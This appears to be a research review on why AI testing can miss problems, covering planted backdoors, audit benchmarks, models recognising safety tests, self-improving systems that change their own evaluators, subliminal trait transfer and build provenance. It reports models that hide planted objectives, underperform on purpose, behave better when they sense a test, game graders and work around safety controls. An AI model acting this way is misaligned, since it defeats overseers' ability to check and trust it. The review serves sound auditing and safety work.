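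A reviewer from another company would probably help. The best single agent wrote a working and secure program for 25% of the security tasks, while at least one of the six agents did so for 44%, and none did for the rest. Agents often recognise a security risk and still deliver the insecure code, as *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* also reports, so a model may be better at spotting a fault than at avoiding it. AI reviewers are good at catching some obvious problems. In Vaid's experiments, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, although many agents went on to cheat after seeing the rejected ones.

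Human maintainers are less likely to share an AI's blind spots, but they have little time. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that most of the agents' unsuccessful changes failed because reviewers abandoned them. One maintainer complained, "This is a LOT to review".

Reviewers could use their time better if they knew how an AI had made a change. If a bank's reviewer learns that one AI wrote both an interest program and its 400 tests, there is little point in running the tests again. The reviewer would do better to read the rounding rule and work out a few payments by hand.

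## Hidden behaviour in finished AI models

Someone who opens the bank's interest program can find the line that handles 29 February and see what it does. A trained language model doesn't have a separate line for each behaviour. Llama 3.3, an open model from the American company Meta, consists of 70 billion numbers that were adjusted gradually during training. Each reply depends on a great many of these numbers, so a tester can look at all of them and still not know how the model will answer a question about tax.

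Testers can't try every input either. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10^100 possible inputs of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that a small change in wording can produce a very different answer, so a good reply to one question is only weak evidence that the next reply will be good.

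### Accidental traits and backdoors

Hidden behaviour can arise without anyone intending it. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, tends to express what looks like emotional distress, but only after several exchanges with a user, so a test that asks one question at a time would miss it. Qwen3.6, from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large-scale automated search had found prompts that trigger this behaviour, but Kane and colleagues saw no sign of it with their own test prompts. They treat both traits as naturally occurring.

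A backdoor, by contrast, is planted deliberately, possibly by an employee, a supplier of training data, or a stranger who altered an open model before sharing it. An accidental trait calls for more training or a warning to users, but a developer who finds a backdoor also has to find out who planted it and what else that person tampered with.

A test of the finished model may not show whether a hidden behaviour was deliberate. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found an unusual pattern in how two Chinese models process politically sensitive topics. They linked it to the later stages of training, but they stress that this does not establish whether anyone installed it on purpose. The developer's instructions and training data might show whether someone did.

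Developers cannot count on safety training to remove a backdoor. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that some implanted behaviours survived safety training, and that training a model against attacks could teach it to hide its trigger.

Testing also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. These assumptions, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, are that some mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. The theorem does not show how common such backdoors are in practice, and its strongest version, in which the tester can read the weights, covers only some simple kinds of model. It also applies only to tests of the finished model,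 so an auditor might still find a backdoor in the records of how the model was made.

### How often an audit finds a planted behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI agent could find a behaviour they had planted in a model. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 one of 14 behaviours and trained it not to confess. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of discouraging confessions, producing 56 models.

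Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many conversations. Others are much narrower. One model leans towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another cheats on programming problems that have no solution.

The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model being audited and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a fairly generous standard. Sheshadri and colleagues audited every model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

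Some of the tools changed how the agent could prompt the suspect model, letting it choose the first words of the model's reply, have the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, or have the model write the user's next message. In a more elaborate version of each tool, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. The white-box tools let the agent see or alter the values the suspect model computes internally.

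| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the reply's first words, with a second model writing prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
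| Altering internal values to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped less than the best black-box ones. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the most effective training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. This counts against the argument by Casper and colleagues that auditors need white-box access, at least with current tools. But the three best tools also require more than an ordinary chat window, because they rely on choosing how a reply begins or taking the model out of its chat format, which many customers can't do.

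The way researchers trained a model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Some models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, the models that learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of models that learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points, and nine of the 12 gave worse results than plain chat.

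A likely reason is that a model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour can reproduce them. The agent succeeded more than 80% of the time when it had such models continue plain text from prompts written by a second model. A model trained only on demonstrations has no such descriptions to repeat, so the agent has to encounter the behaviour and recognise it.

An auditor who receives only a finished model usually does not know which group it resembles. A clean audit would be fairly reassuring if the chance of finding a planted behaviour were 80%, but much less so if it were 22%. Knowing how the developer trained the model would therefore help the auditor interpret the test, even if the training records contained nothing suspicious.

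Repeating the audit helps only up to a point, because the agent's failures cluster on particular behaviours. With chat alone, it identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Ten attempts can therefore miss some behaviours more often than the 8% or so expected if each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success. For behaviours the agent rarely finds, a different tool may help more than another attempt with the same one. When the agent could have the model write the user's next message, it found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers in 15 of 16 audits of one model, because the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

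Good evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. In two-thirds of the audits that offered the simple text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. In other audits it followed false leads, because models pressed to be honest often reported faults they did not have. With the model that cheats on programming problems, one white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

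All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by short, narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop gradually.

### Two newer detection methods

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues published in September 2026 does not require the auditor to suspect anything in particular. The auditor trains a second model, which must be trustworthy, to imitate the audited model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns only the audited model's ordinary behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how much their internal values differ. The largest differences point to subjects on which the audited model does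 something unusual.

One of the test models responds strangely to people who are obsessed with Harry Potter. The method ranked a group of prompts about Harry Potter in general first out of 518 groups, which would give an auditor a good clue even without the exact trigger. It ranked relevant prompts well above chance for all eight models with backdoors. It also worked well on a model that deliberately underperformed on multiple-choice questions and on one that had learned to cheat at coding. The signal for political censorship was weaker, and for one of the two Chinese models no relevant group reached the top ten.

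These results depend partly on the choice of prompts. The researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain something similar. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no ordinary prompt comes close to it and the method is unlikely to find it. The suspect models were also small, with at most nine billion parameters.

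The method only ranks groups of prompts, so it has no simple false-alarm rate. Some group will always come first, even in a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues use the top 5% as a threshold, which would flag about 26 of the 518 groups in a model with nothing wrong. A person then has to investigate them. The researchers also warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

The method that Kane and colleagues published in November 2026 starts from a particular suspicion. The auditor collects examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, but lets only a small fraction of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour more easily than one that does not. To measure this, the auditor scores how strongly the model displays the behaviour after training, and calculates

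recovered share = score after training a fraction of the numbers ÷ score after training all of them

For Qwen3.6, training 5% of the numbers gave a recovered share of 0.64 for false claims of having run code. The share was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the earlier search had not found in the model.

In another experiment, Kane and colleagues made five models with hidden behaviours and paired each with a similar model without the behaviour. Ten ways of prompting for signs of the behaviour failed to tell the two groups apart, but limited training distinguished the models in all five pairs. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, although the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviours. The researchers had chosen AuditBench models that displayed their behaviours clearly, so these were not the hardest cases.

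This method needs permission to train the model, examples of every behaviour the auditor wants to check, and other models or behaviours for comparison. Without a comparison, an auditor might mistake a behaviour that is easy to learn for one that was already there. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives a false positive or misses a real behaviour. It can be insensitive, because a model with a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished had trouble learning even that habit under limited training. A positive result also doesn't show what triggers the behaviour.

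An auditor could use the first method to find a subject and the second to test a specific suspicion about it. The auditor may also find reasons for suspicion in the developer's records, and can search them without having to guess what triggers the hidden behaviour.

### When auditors can also read the training data

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of check comes from an exercise at Anthropic, which Samuel Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used during its training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three teams had the model itself and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read replies, and did not find it.

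This result is what one would expect, but the experiment was small. If one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, such as skill or luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. Nobody can repeat the exercise with the same people, because they now know the answer.

The comparison also does not establish how much the training data contributed, because the successful teams could both search that data and examine the model's internal values, and they did both. In this report's terms, they combined a stronger product test with part of a process audit. A cleaner experiment would give some teams only the weights and others only the data.

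The data in this exercise was also unusually informative, since it included documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A team that found a few of them would have had a strong lead. AuditBench suggests that models trained on such documents are easier to audit even without the data, so the fourth team's failure is more surprising and the other teams' success is less so. All four teams also knew it was an exercise, which gave them more reason to keep looking than an auditor of an ordinary product would have.

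Other studies found similar results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in a later exercise, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that reviewing the training data revealed what outside tests missed.

In all these cases the researchers had planted the behaviour on purpose. An accidental trait may leave no such obvious trace in the data. There may be no document that explains why Gemma expresses distress after a long conversation. A model can also pick up traits from another model through data that looks harmless.

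### Models that recognise a test

A tester who has the right prompt can still get a misleading result if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. If one transcript of each kind is picked at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rates the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 89% of the time. The figure for the weakest model was 76%, and guessing would give 50%. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

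These figures measure what models can do when asked, which is probably more than they do unprompted. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's own traffic. The style of the AI in a transcript also affects the judgement. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, regardless of who had been talking to it.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as examples from the same research. Testers also cannot rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. Anthropic found significant rates of awareness in its Mythos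 5 model, and the model did not always put it into words.

Recognising a test would do little harm if it never affected a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, but saying so had little effect on what they did. But the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which deleting a model's reasoning about tests made it act covertly more often, and inserting such reasoning made it do so less often.

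An experiment at OpenAI may explain some of the disagreement. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

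A small experiment on Anthropic's models found a change in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

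Anthropic's own audits also suggest that awareness of being tested affects what its models do. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company used tools that read a model's internal values to look for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. An AI judge linked these signs to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the audit's results for the effect of awareness.

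Ability scores can also become unreliable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the protected answers. A correct answer obtained this way is weak evidence of the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean safety result. Suppose a model passes all 1,000 test cases but recognises 900 of them as tests, and it misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test. Only the other 100 cases are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its failure rate there rises from 0.3% to 3%. Even 3% may be too low, because the 100 unrecognised cases may include few of the situations that matter most. Scenarios with very high stakes are probably easier to recognise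 as tests, since real users seldom present them.

Some evaluators have concluded that they cannot interpret such results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

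Testers can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, or by using white-box access to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal values until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This check is useful, but it depends on finding the right values to adjust.

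Developers can also examine the model's training and its real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 combines an automated audit of behaviour with a review of training data and an analysis of the model's internal values. Anthropic also monitored the model's work inside the company and found that in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it checked, the model had worked around safety controls or started other agents with permission checks turned off. Such monitoring avoids artificial tests, which the model might recognise, but it can find a problem only after the model has started work.

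## AI systems that build other AI systems

An undetected flaw in a language model matters more if the model then helps to build its successor. Suppose a company asks its current model to build a better one for answering customers' tax questions. People set the goal and approve the result. In between, the AI chooses and writes the training data, writes the training code, runs experiments, grades each trial version's answers and decides what to try next. When the company tests the successor, its chance of finding a mistake depends partly on the step where the AI made it.

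Mistakes in the data are often easy to find. If the AI leaves out inheritance tax, the successor will answer badly on that subject, and the company can discover this by asking a few questions. But if the AI accidentally includes the test questions, the successor will score too well, and the company will find out only by asking new questions or searching the data.

A serious bug in the training code is usually obvious, because training crashes or the successor writes nonsense. A mild bug is much harder to notice. If the code skips a tenth of the data, the successor may still be better than the current model, and the company has no bug-free version to compare it with. A programmer could find the bug by reading the code.

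An AI that is building a successor can be misled by a lucky experimental result. A useless change that happened to score well once may not harm the successor, but the AI will keep relying on a false conclusion, and nobody can detect this by examining the successor. Chen and colleagues describe a project that re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

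If the AI grades badly, the successor learns to satisfy the grader. In a robotics project that Chen and colleagues discuss, changes kept passing their tests, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The program that judged the robot's reach used a spherical boundary, and the AI learned to stop exactly on its surface. Anyone watching the robot could have seen it fail, but wrong answers to difficult questions are less obvious. When the model mentioned earlier learned to satisfy its own judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

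The AI may also get worse at deciding what to try next, so later models might improve more slowly or in the wrong direction. The present successor may be unharmed, and testing its tax answers would not reveal the problem.

### Claims about the model and claims about the process

Chen and colleagues use the term "improver" for the procedure that proposes changes. The improver may stay the same throughout a project, but in the most ambitious form of recursive self-improvement, the AI also improves the improver, so each round could make the next more productive.

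A good test can support the claim that the successor is better than the current model, because that claim is about the product. The company might also claim that its process would produce a better model again if it started over, that gains accumulate from round to round, or that the improver itself has improved. These claims are about the process, and a better successor does not establish any of them, since one lucky run with an unchanged improver could also produce it.

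Chen and colleagues examined papers posted online up to 17 October 2026 to find out how often researchers have evidence for such claims. In 90 studies, researchers described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these studies, 90% tested the product beyond the tasks used to develop it, but only 60% used tasks that had played no part in any selection.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies that reported it |
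|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on tasks kept out of all selection | 54 of 90 |
| Gains accumulate | Tests of the system at several stages, not only at the end | 27 of the 45 that made the claim |
| Gains repeat | Tests of the results of at least two runs of the whole process | 20 of 90 |
| The improver has improved | An earlier and a later improver, given the same start and equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that made the claim |

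The figure of 60% is probably too high. An AI assistant first classified every paper, and a person independently classified a random sample. When the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. In the corrected sample, 45% of the self-improvement studies used tasks that played no part in selection, and 14% tested repeated runs. The gap between the two kinds of evidence remains, although the sample contained only 22 self-improvement studies.

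A missing test does not make a claim false, and researchers may have run tests they did not report. Repeating the whole process is expensive when each run trains a model, but that does not fully explain the last row of the table. Of the 26 studies claiming a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, and 22 of those comparisons favoured the new process. Most of these comparisons could not separate the improver's skill from the condition of the system it was working on.

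### How to tell whether the improver has improved

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero on a test. Suppose A knows almost nothing about tax, while B knows a lot but writes its answers in a format that the grading program rejects. Any improver can add 10 points to A by teaching it a few rules, or 80 points to B by correcting the format.

Suppose that an early round of a project starts from A and gains 10 points, and a later round starts from B and gains 80. By assumption the improver made no difference, yet it appears to have become eight times as good. Comparing only rounds with the same starting score does not fix this, because both rounds started at zero.

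The record of the project fits a second explanation equally well, in which the improver really did become better:

| Improver and starting system | Did the project try it? | Gain if all improvers are equal | Gain if the later improver is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver, A | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Later improver, A | No | 10 | 80 |
| Earlier improver, B | No | 80 | 10 |
| Later improver, B | Yes | 80 | 80 |

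The explanations disagree only about the combinations that the project never tried. In symbols, let g(s, I) be the average gain when improver I works on system s. The project reveals g(A, earlier) and g(B, later). To claim that the later improver is better at working on A is to claim that

g(A, later) > g(A, earlier)

and the project has no measurement of the left-hand side.

More runs of the same kind would not solve this. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the system completely determines which improver works on it, no number of runs can rule out that the choice of improver makes no difference. Real projects may not fit this assumption exactly, since chance can lead two runs to the same system with different improvers. The same problem can also hide an improver's progress, since gains may shrink as the system nears a perfect score.

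The solution is a swap test, in which the researchers make two copies of A, hand one to the earlier improver and the other to the later one, give both improvers the same budget, and test both copies on tasks that neither improver used. If the improvers are equal, both copies should gain about 10 points. If the later improver is better in the way the table describes, its copy should gain 80.

In one of the four studies that met this standard, the later improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In another, the later improver was better than the original when the language model it ran on was GPT-4, but not when it was the weaker GPT-3.5.

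A project can produce a much better AI agent without showing that the system making the improvements has itself improved. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run in which a system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code and kept seven. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers had developed over two years. But that human-built agent had proposed all the rewrites, and it did not change during the run. The researchers later let one of the new agents propose rewrites instead. Chen and colleagues report that, in three runs each from the same starting point, the new agent averaged a score of 0.780 and the human-built agent 0.782. The researchers called the result inconclusive.

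A swap test is still a kind of product test, because it treats the improver as a finished product and measures what it can do. To run one, the developer must have kept the earlier improver and a copy of the starting system. A customer who receives only the final model cannot run the test.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often make a smaller or cheaper model by training it on text that another model wrote. They call the new model the student and the other the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits that the text never mentions, an effect known as subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered the sequences and trained a student on them, and the student developed a preference for owls too.

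Other researchers have confirmed the effect, but its strength varies a great deal. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found it strong in a Qwen model, weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in Ministral. The effect was larger when the teacher favoured a politician than when it favoured an animal. A Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary numbers. With a few animals the effect was reversed, and the student named the teacher's favourite less often.

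An auditor who read the numbers would probably notice nothing unusual. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher model's sequences from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A record of which model wrote the data would be more useful than the numbers themselves, because the auditor could then test the student model for that model's known faults.

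Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations, the values it computes internally, in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift and so also comes to prefer owls. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Other models represent the same ideas differently, which would explain why the effect usually requires the teacher and student to share an underlying model.

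The way developers train the student matters too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect when they trained a small add-on to the student, but not when they adjusted all of the student's own numbers. The effect was also weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and it depended on the standing instructions that the student received before each question. In one experiment, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal in about 50% of answers when these instructions were the same as in training, but in only 13% without them, not far above the 9% for an untrained model. A tester who leaves out the instructions that customers' copies will use could therefore miss an inherited trait.

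Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) calls it general because it appeared in all eight new tasks the researchers tried. The paper also reports a method that can identify and prevent the effect. The two descriptions are compatible, since an effect can occur with many kinds of data and still require a particular kind of training.

More serious traits than a fondness for owls can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) describes a teacher with a harmless backdoor that made it answer in French about 95% of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers did so 23.5% of the time, and never when the name was a man's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the same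 model without this training. A skill at counting letters also passed to a student based on the same model as the teacher, but not to one based on a different model. The researchers used somewhat artificial training methods and have not established how much the effect matters for commercial models.

One model can pass a trait to another even if it only grades the other's outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student model write invented words or numbers, which were scored by a judge model that preferred a certain animal. The student never saw any text from the judge, but its preference moved towards the judge's in 17 of 48 settings. The effects were small. In one example they give, the odds of one animal's name against another's changed by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

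Using unrelated models as teachers and judges therefore seems sensible, though it may not always work. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that a preference for a particular name could pass from teacher to student even when the two models did not share a starting point. An auditor could detect this preference in the finished student because the name became unusually likely to appear. But none of the four audits Madl tried detected a tendency to agree with users who are wrong, although Madl could still measure it by testing how the student responded to false claims. Madl attributes the audits' failure to the tendency depending mainly on the model's internal computation and not on particular words, which leaves no unusually likely word for an auditor to find.

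### Do flaws build up from one model to the next?

There is a good argument that if a new model passes thorough testing, developers do not need to examine the models it came from. A test measures the model as it is, so a flaw passed down through ten generations should be as easy to find as a new one.

Flaws also do not necessarily grow. During the eight-day run that Srikanth and colleagues describe, the rate at which agents exploited faulty scoring on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent, although nobody had selected for this. It may have helped that the system kept a rewrite only if it did better on evaluations the agent could not see. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one run, in which the AI rewrote an agent's code without retraining the underlying language model.

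Inherited traits may also fade. The student in the French experiment showed the backdoor about a quarter as often as its teacher. If that ratio held for every later student, the backdoor would appear in about 6% of the relevant prompts after two generations and 1.4% after three. But Dubiński and colleagues measured only one generation, and the calculation assumes that training does not reward the trait.

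When training does reward a trait, the trait can grow. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. It rose again with GPT-5.4. Staff then noticed that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for only 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins.

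The habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures came from a scoring rule meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. The rule tended to give higher marks to answers that mentioned them. The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting. Training data can include text from earlier models, and OpenAI found many examples of the habit in the data used to train GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

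This case gives some support to both sides. Users and staff noticed the habit in finished models, without any audit of the process. But the usual scores and training measurements had not revealed it, and OpenAI found the cause only by examining the rewards and the training data. By then, the company had begun training the next model. Goblins are also unusually easy to notice, and a slight tendency to recommend one company's pensions could have spread in the same way unnoticed.

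*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) provides more worrying evidence. The researchers repeatedly trained models on their own output, starting with safe answers. The models became less safe over successive rounds, even though the original model had not appeared unsafe. The researchers have only an initial hypothesis about the cause, and they have not yet studied whether the same thing happens in AI agents that improve themselves by other methods.

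Thorough testing should catch a gradual decline in safety across generations of models, but only if testers compare each model with the right standard. Suppose a company's first model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and the company accepts any successor that is at most half a point worse than the model before it. After ten generations the refusal rate could be 94%, so the share of dangerous requests answered would have risen from 1% to 6% even though every model passed. To avoid this, *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring change against the original model. A fixed minimum score would also work, and neither method requires an audit of the design process.

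Fixed standards are less helpful if the AI also changes the tests. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that revising an evaluator with outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots, but says that earlier studies of misbehaviour do not by themselves establish drift across updates. In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring rules or tests, and eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference for checking the changes. Scores in such a project could rise because the models are improving or because the tests are getting easier. To tell which, someone would have to examine how the tests had changed or rerun the old ones.

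Testing is weakest when an AI has deliberately planted an objective in the successor it builds. In *RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026), an auditor working from the finished successor identified the planted objective in a third of runs, but also flagged 36% of successors that had no planted objective.

There is fairly good evidence that flaws can build up from one model to the next, but little evidence of how often this happens in commercial development. Testing every model against a fixed standard is probably enough to catch a decline in anything people know how to measure. Such tests are much less likely to catch traits that nobody has thought to measure, and a model that passes with such a trait may then write the training data for the next one.

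## Records of how a thing was made

If a company finds a bad trait in one of its models, it will want to know which later models were trained on text that the faulty model wrote. Testing every later model for the trait would take time and might miss it. A good record of where each model's training data came from would show directly which models were trained on that text. An artifact's provenance is a verifiable record of where it and its ingredients came from.

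An auditor is most likely to ask for a program's source code and build history, a model's training data, and the logs and written reasoning of AI agents. Some of these records are much easier to fake than others.

### Why reading the source code is not enough

People write programs as source code. Another program, the compiler, translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in the source code of the bank's interest program still has to establish that the bank is running a binary made from that code.

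In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that tampering can leave no trace in a program's source code. He described an altered compiler that added a secret password to the program that checks users' logins. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source code would not remove the tampering, because programmers normally build a new compiler with the old one, and the altered one recognised the compiler's source code and inserted the tampering again. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have used any program that handles other programs, which now includes AI coding agents.

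*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. It also describes a way to detect such tampering. An auditor who suspects compiler A and has its source code, s, needs a second, unrelated compiler, T.

1. The auditor compiles s with T. The result, B, should behave as A is supposed to behave, although the two files will look different because different compilers made them.
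2. The auditor compiles s again, this time with B, to get C.
3. The auditor compares C with A, bit by bit.

If A came from s, then A and B are two versions of the same compiler and should turn the same source code into the same file, so C will be identical to A. If A contains something that is not in s, C will differ from A, because A played no part in making C. The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. The auditor can check this beforehand by compiling s with A and confirming that the result is identical to A.

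T can have faults, or even have been tampered with, as long as it does not tamper with A in the same way. Wheeler therefore recommends a compiler from a different maker, or one that is older than A. In a demonstration, he used the much larger gcc to check a small compiler called tcc.

A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code. If somebody wrote a backdoor into the source code, the binary will contain it too, but someone reading the source has a chance of finding it.

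### Rebuilding a program to check it

The same kind of comparison works for ordinary programs. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. An independent party can then rebuild the program and compare its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, with the hash of the published version. To avoid detection, an attacker who tampered with the maker's build computer would also have to tamper with the rebuilder's.

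Many builds are not reproducible, often for trivial reasons, such as build tools writing the date into the file or listing its contents in a different order each time. Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, used two automatic tools to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular Python packages, which many AI projects depend on.

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt successfully | 7,106 | 5,908 |
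| Source code matched the published package | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Rebuilt file identical to the published one | 1,092 | 1,131 |

Only about one release in ten passed the strictest comparison. Most of the differences were in descriptive files, for example in a line giving the version of the packaging tool. Dietrich and colleagues wrote a program that ignores kinds of difference listed as harmless, so an auditor who uses it has to trust the list. Among rebuilds with matching source code, the program accepted 60% of Macaron's and 79% of OSS Rebuild's.

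About 42% of Macaron's failures came from problems finding the right source code. In one case, a package's signed build record pointed to the version of the code that had started the release process, one step before the developers updated the version number. Macaron built that code successfully, but the result was version 1.5.1 of the package instead of 1.5.2.

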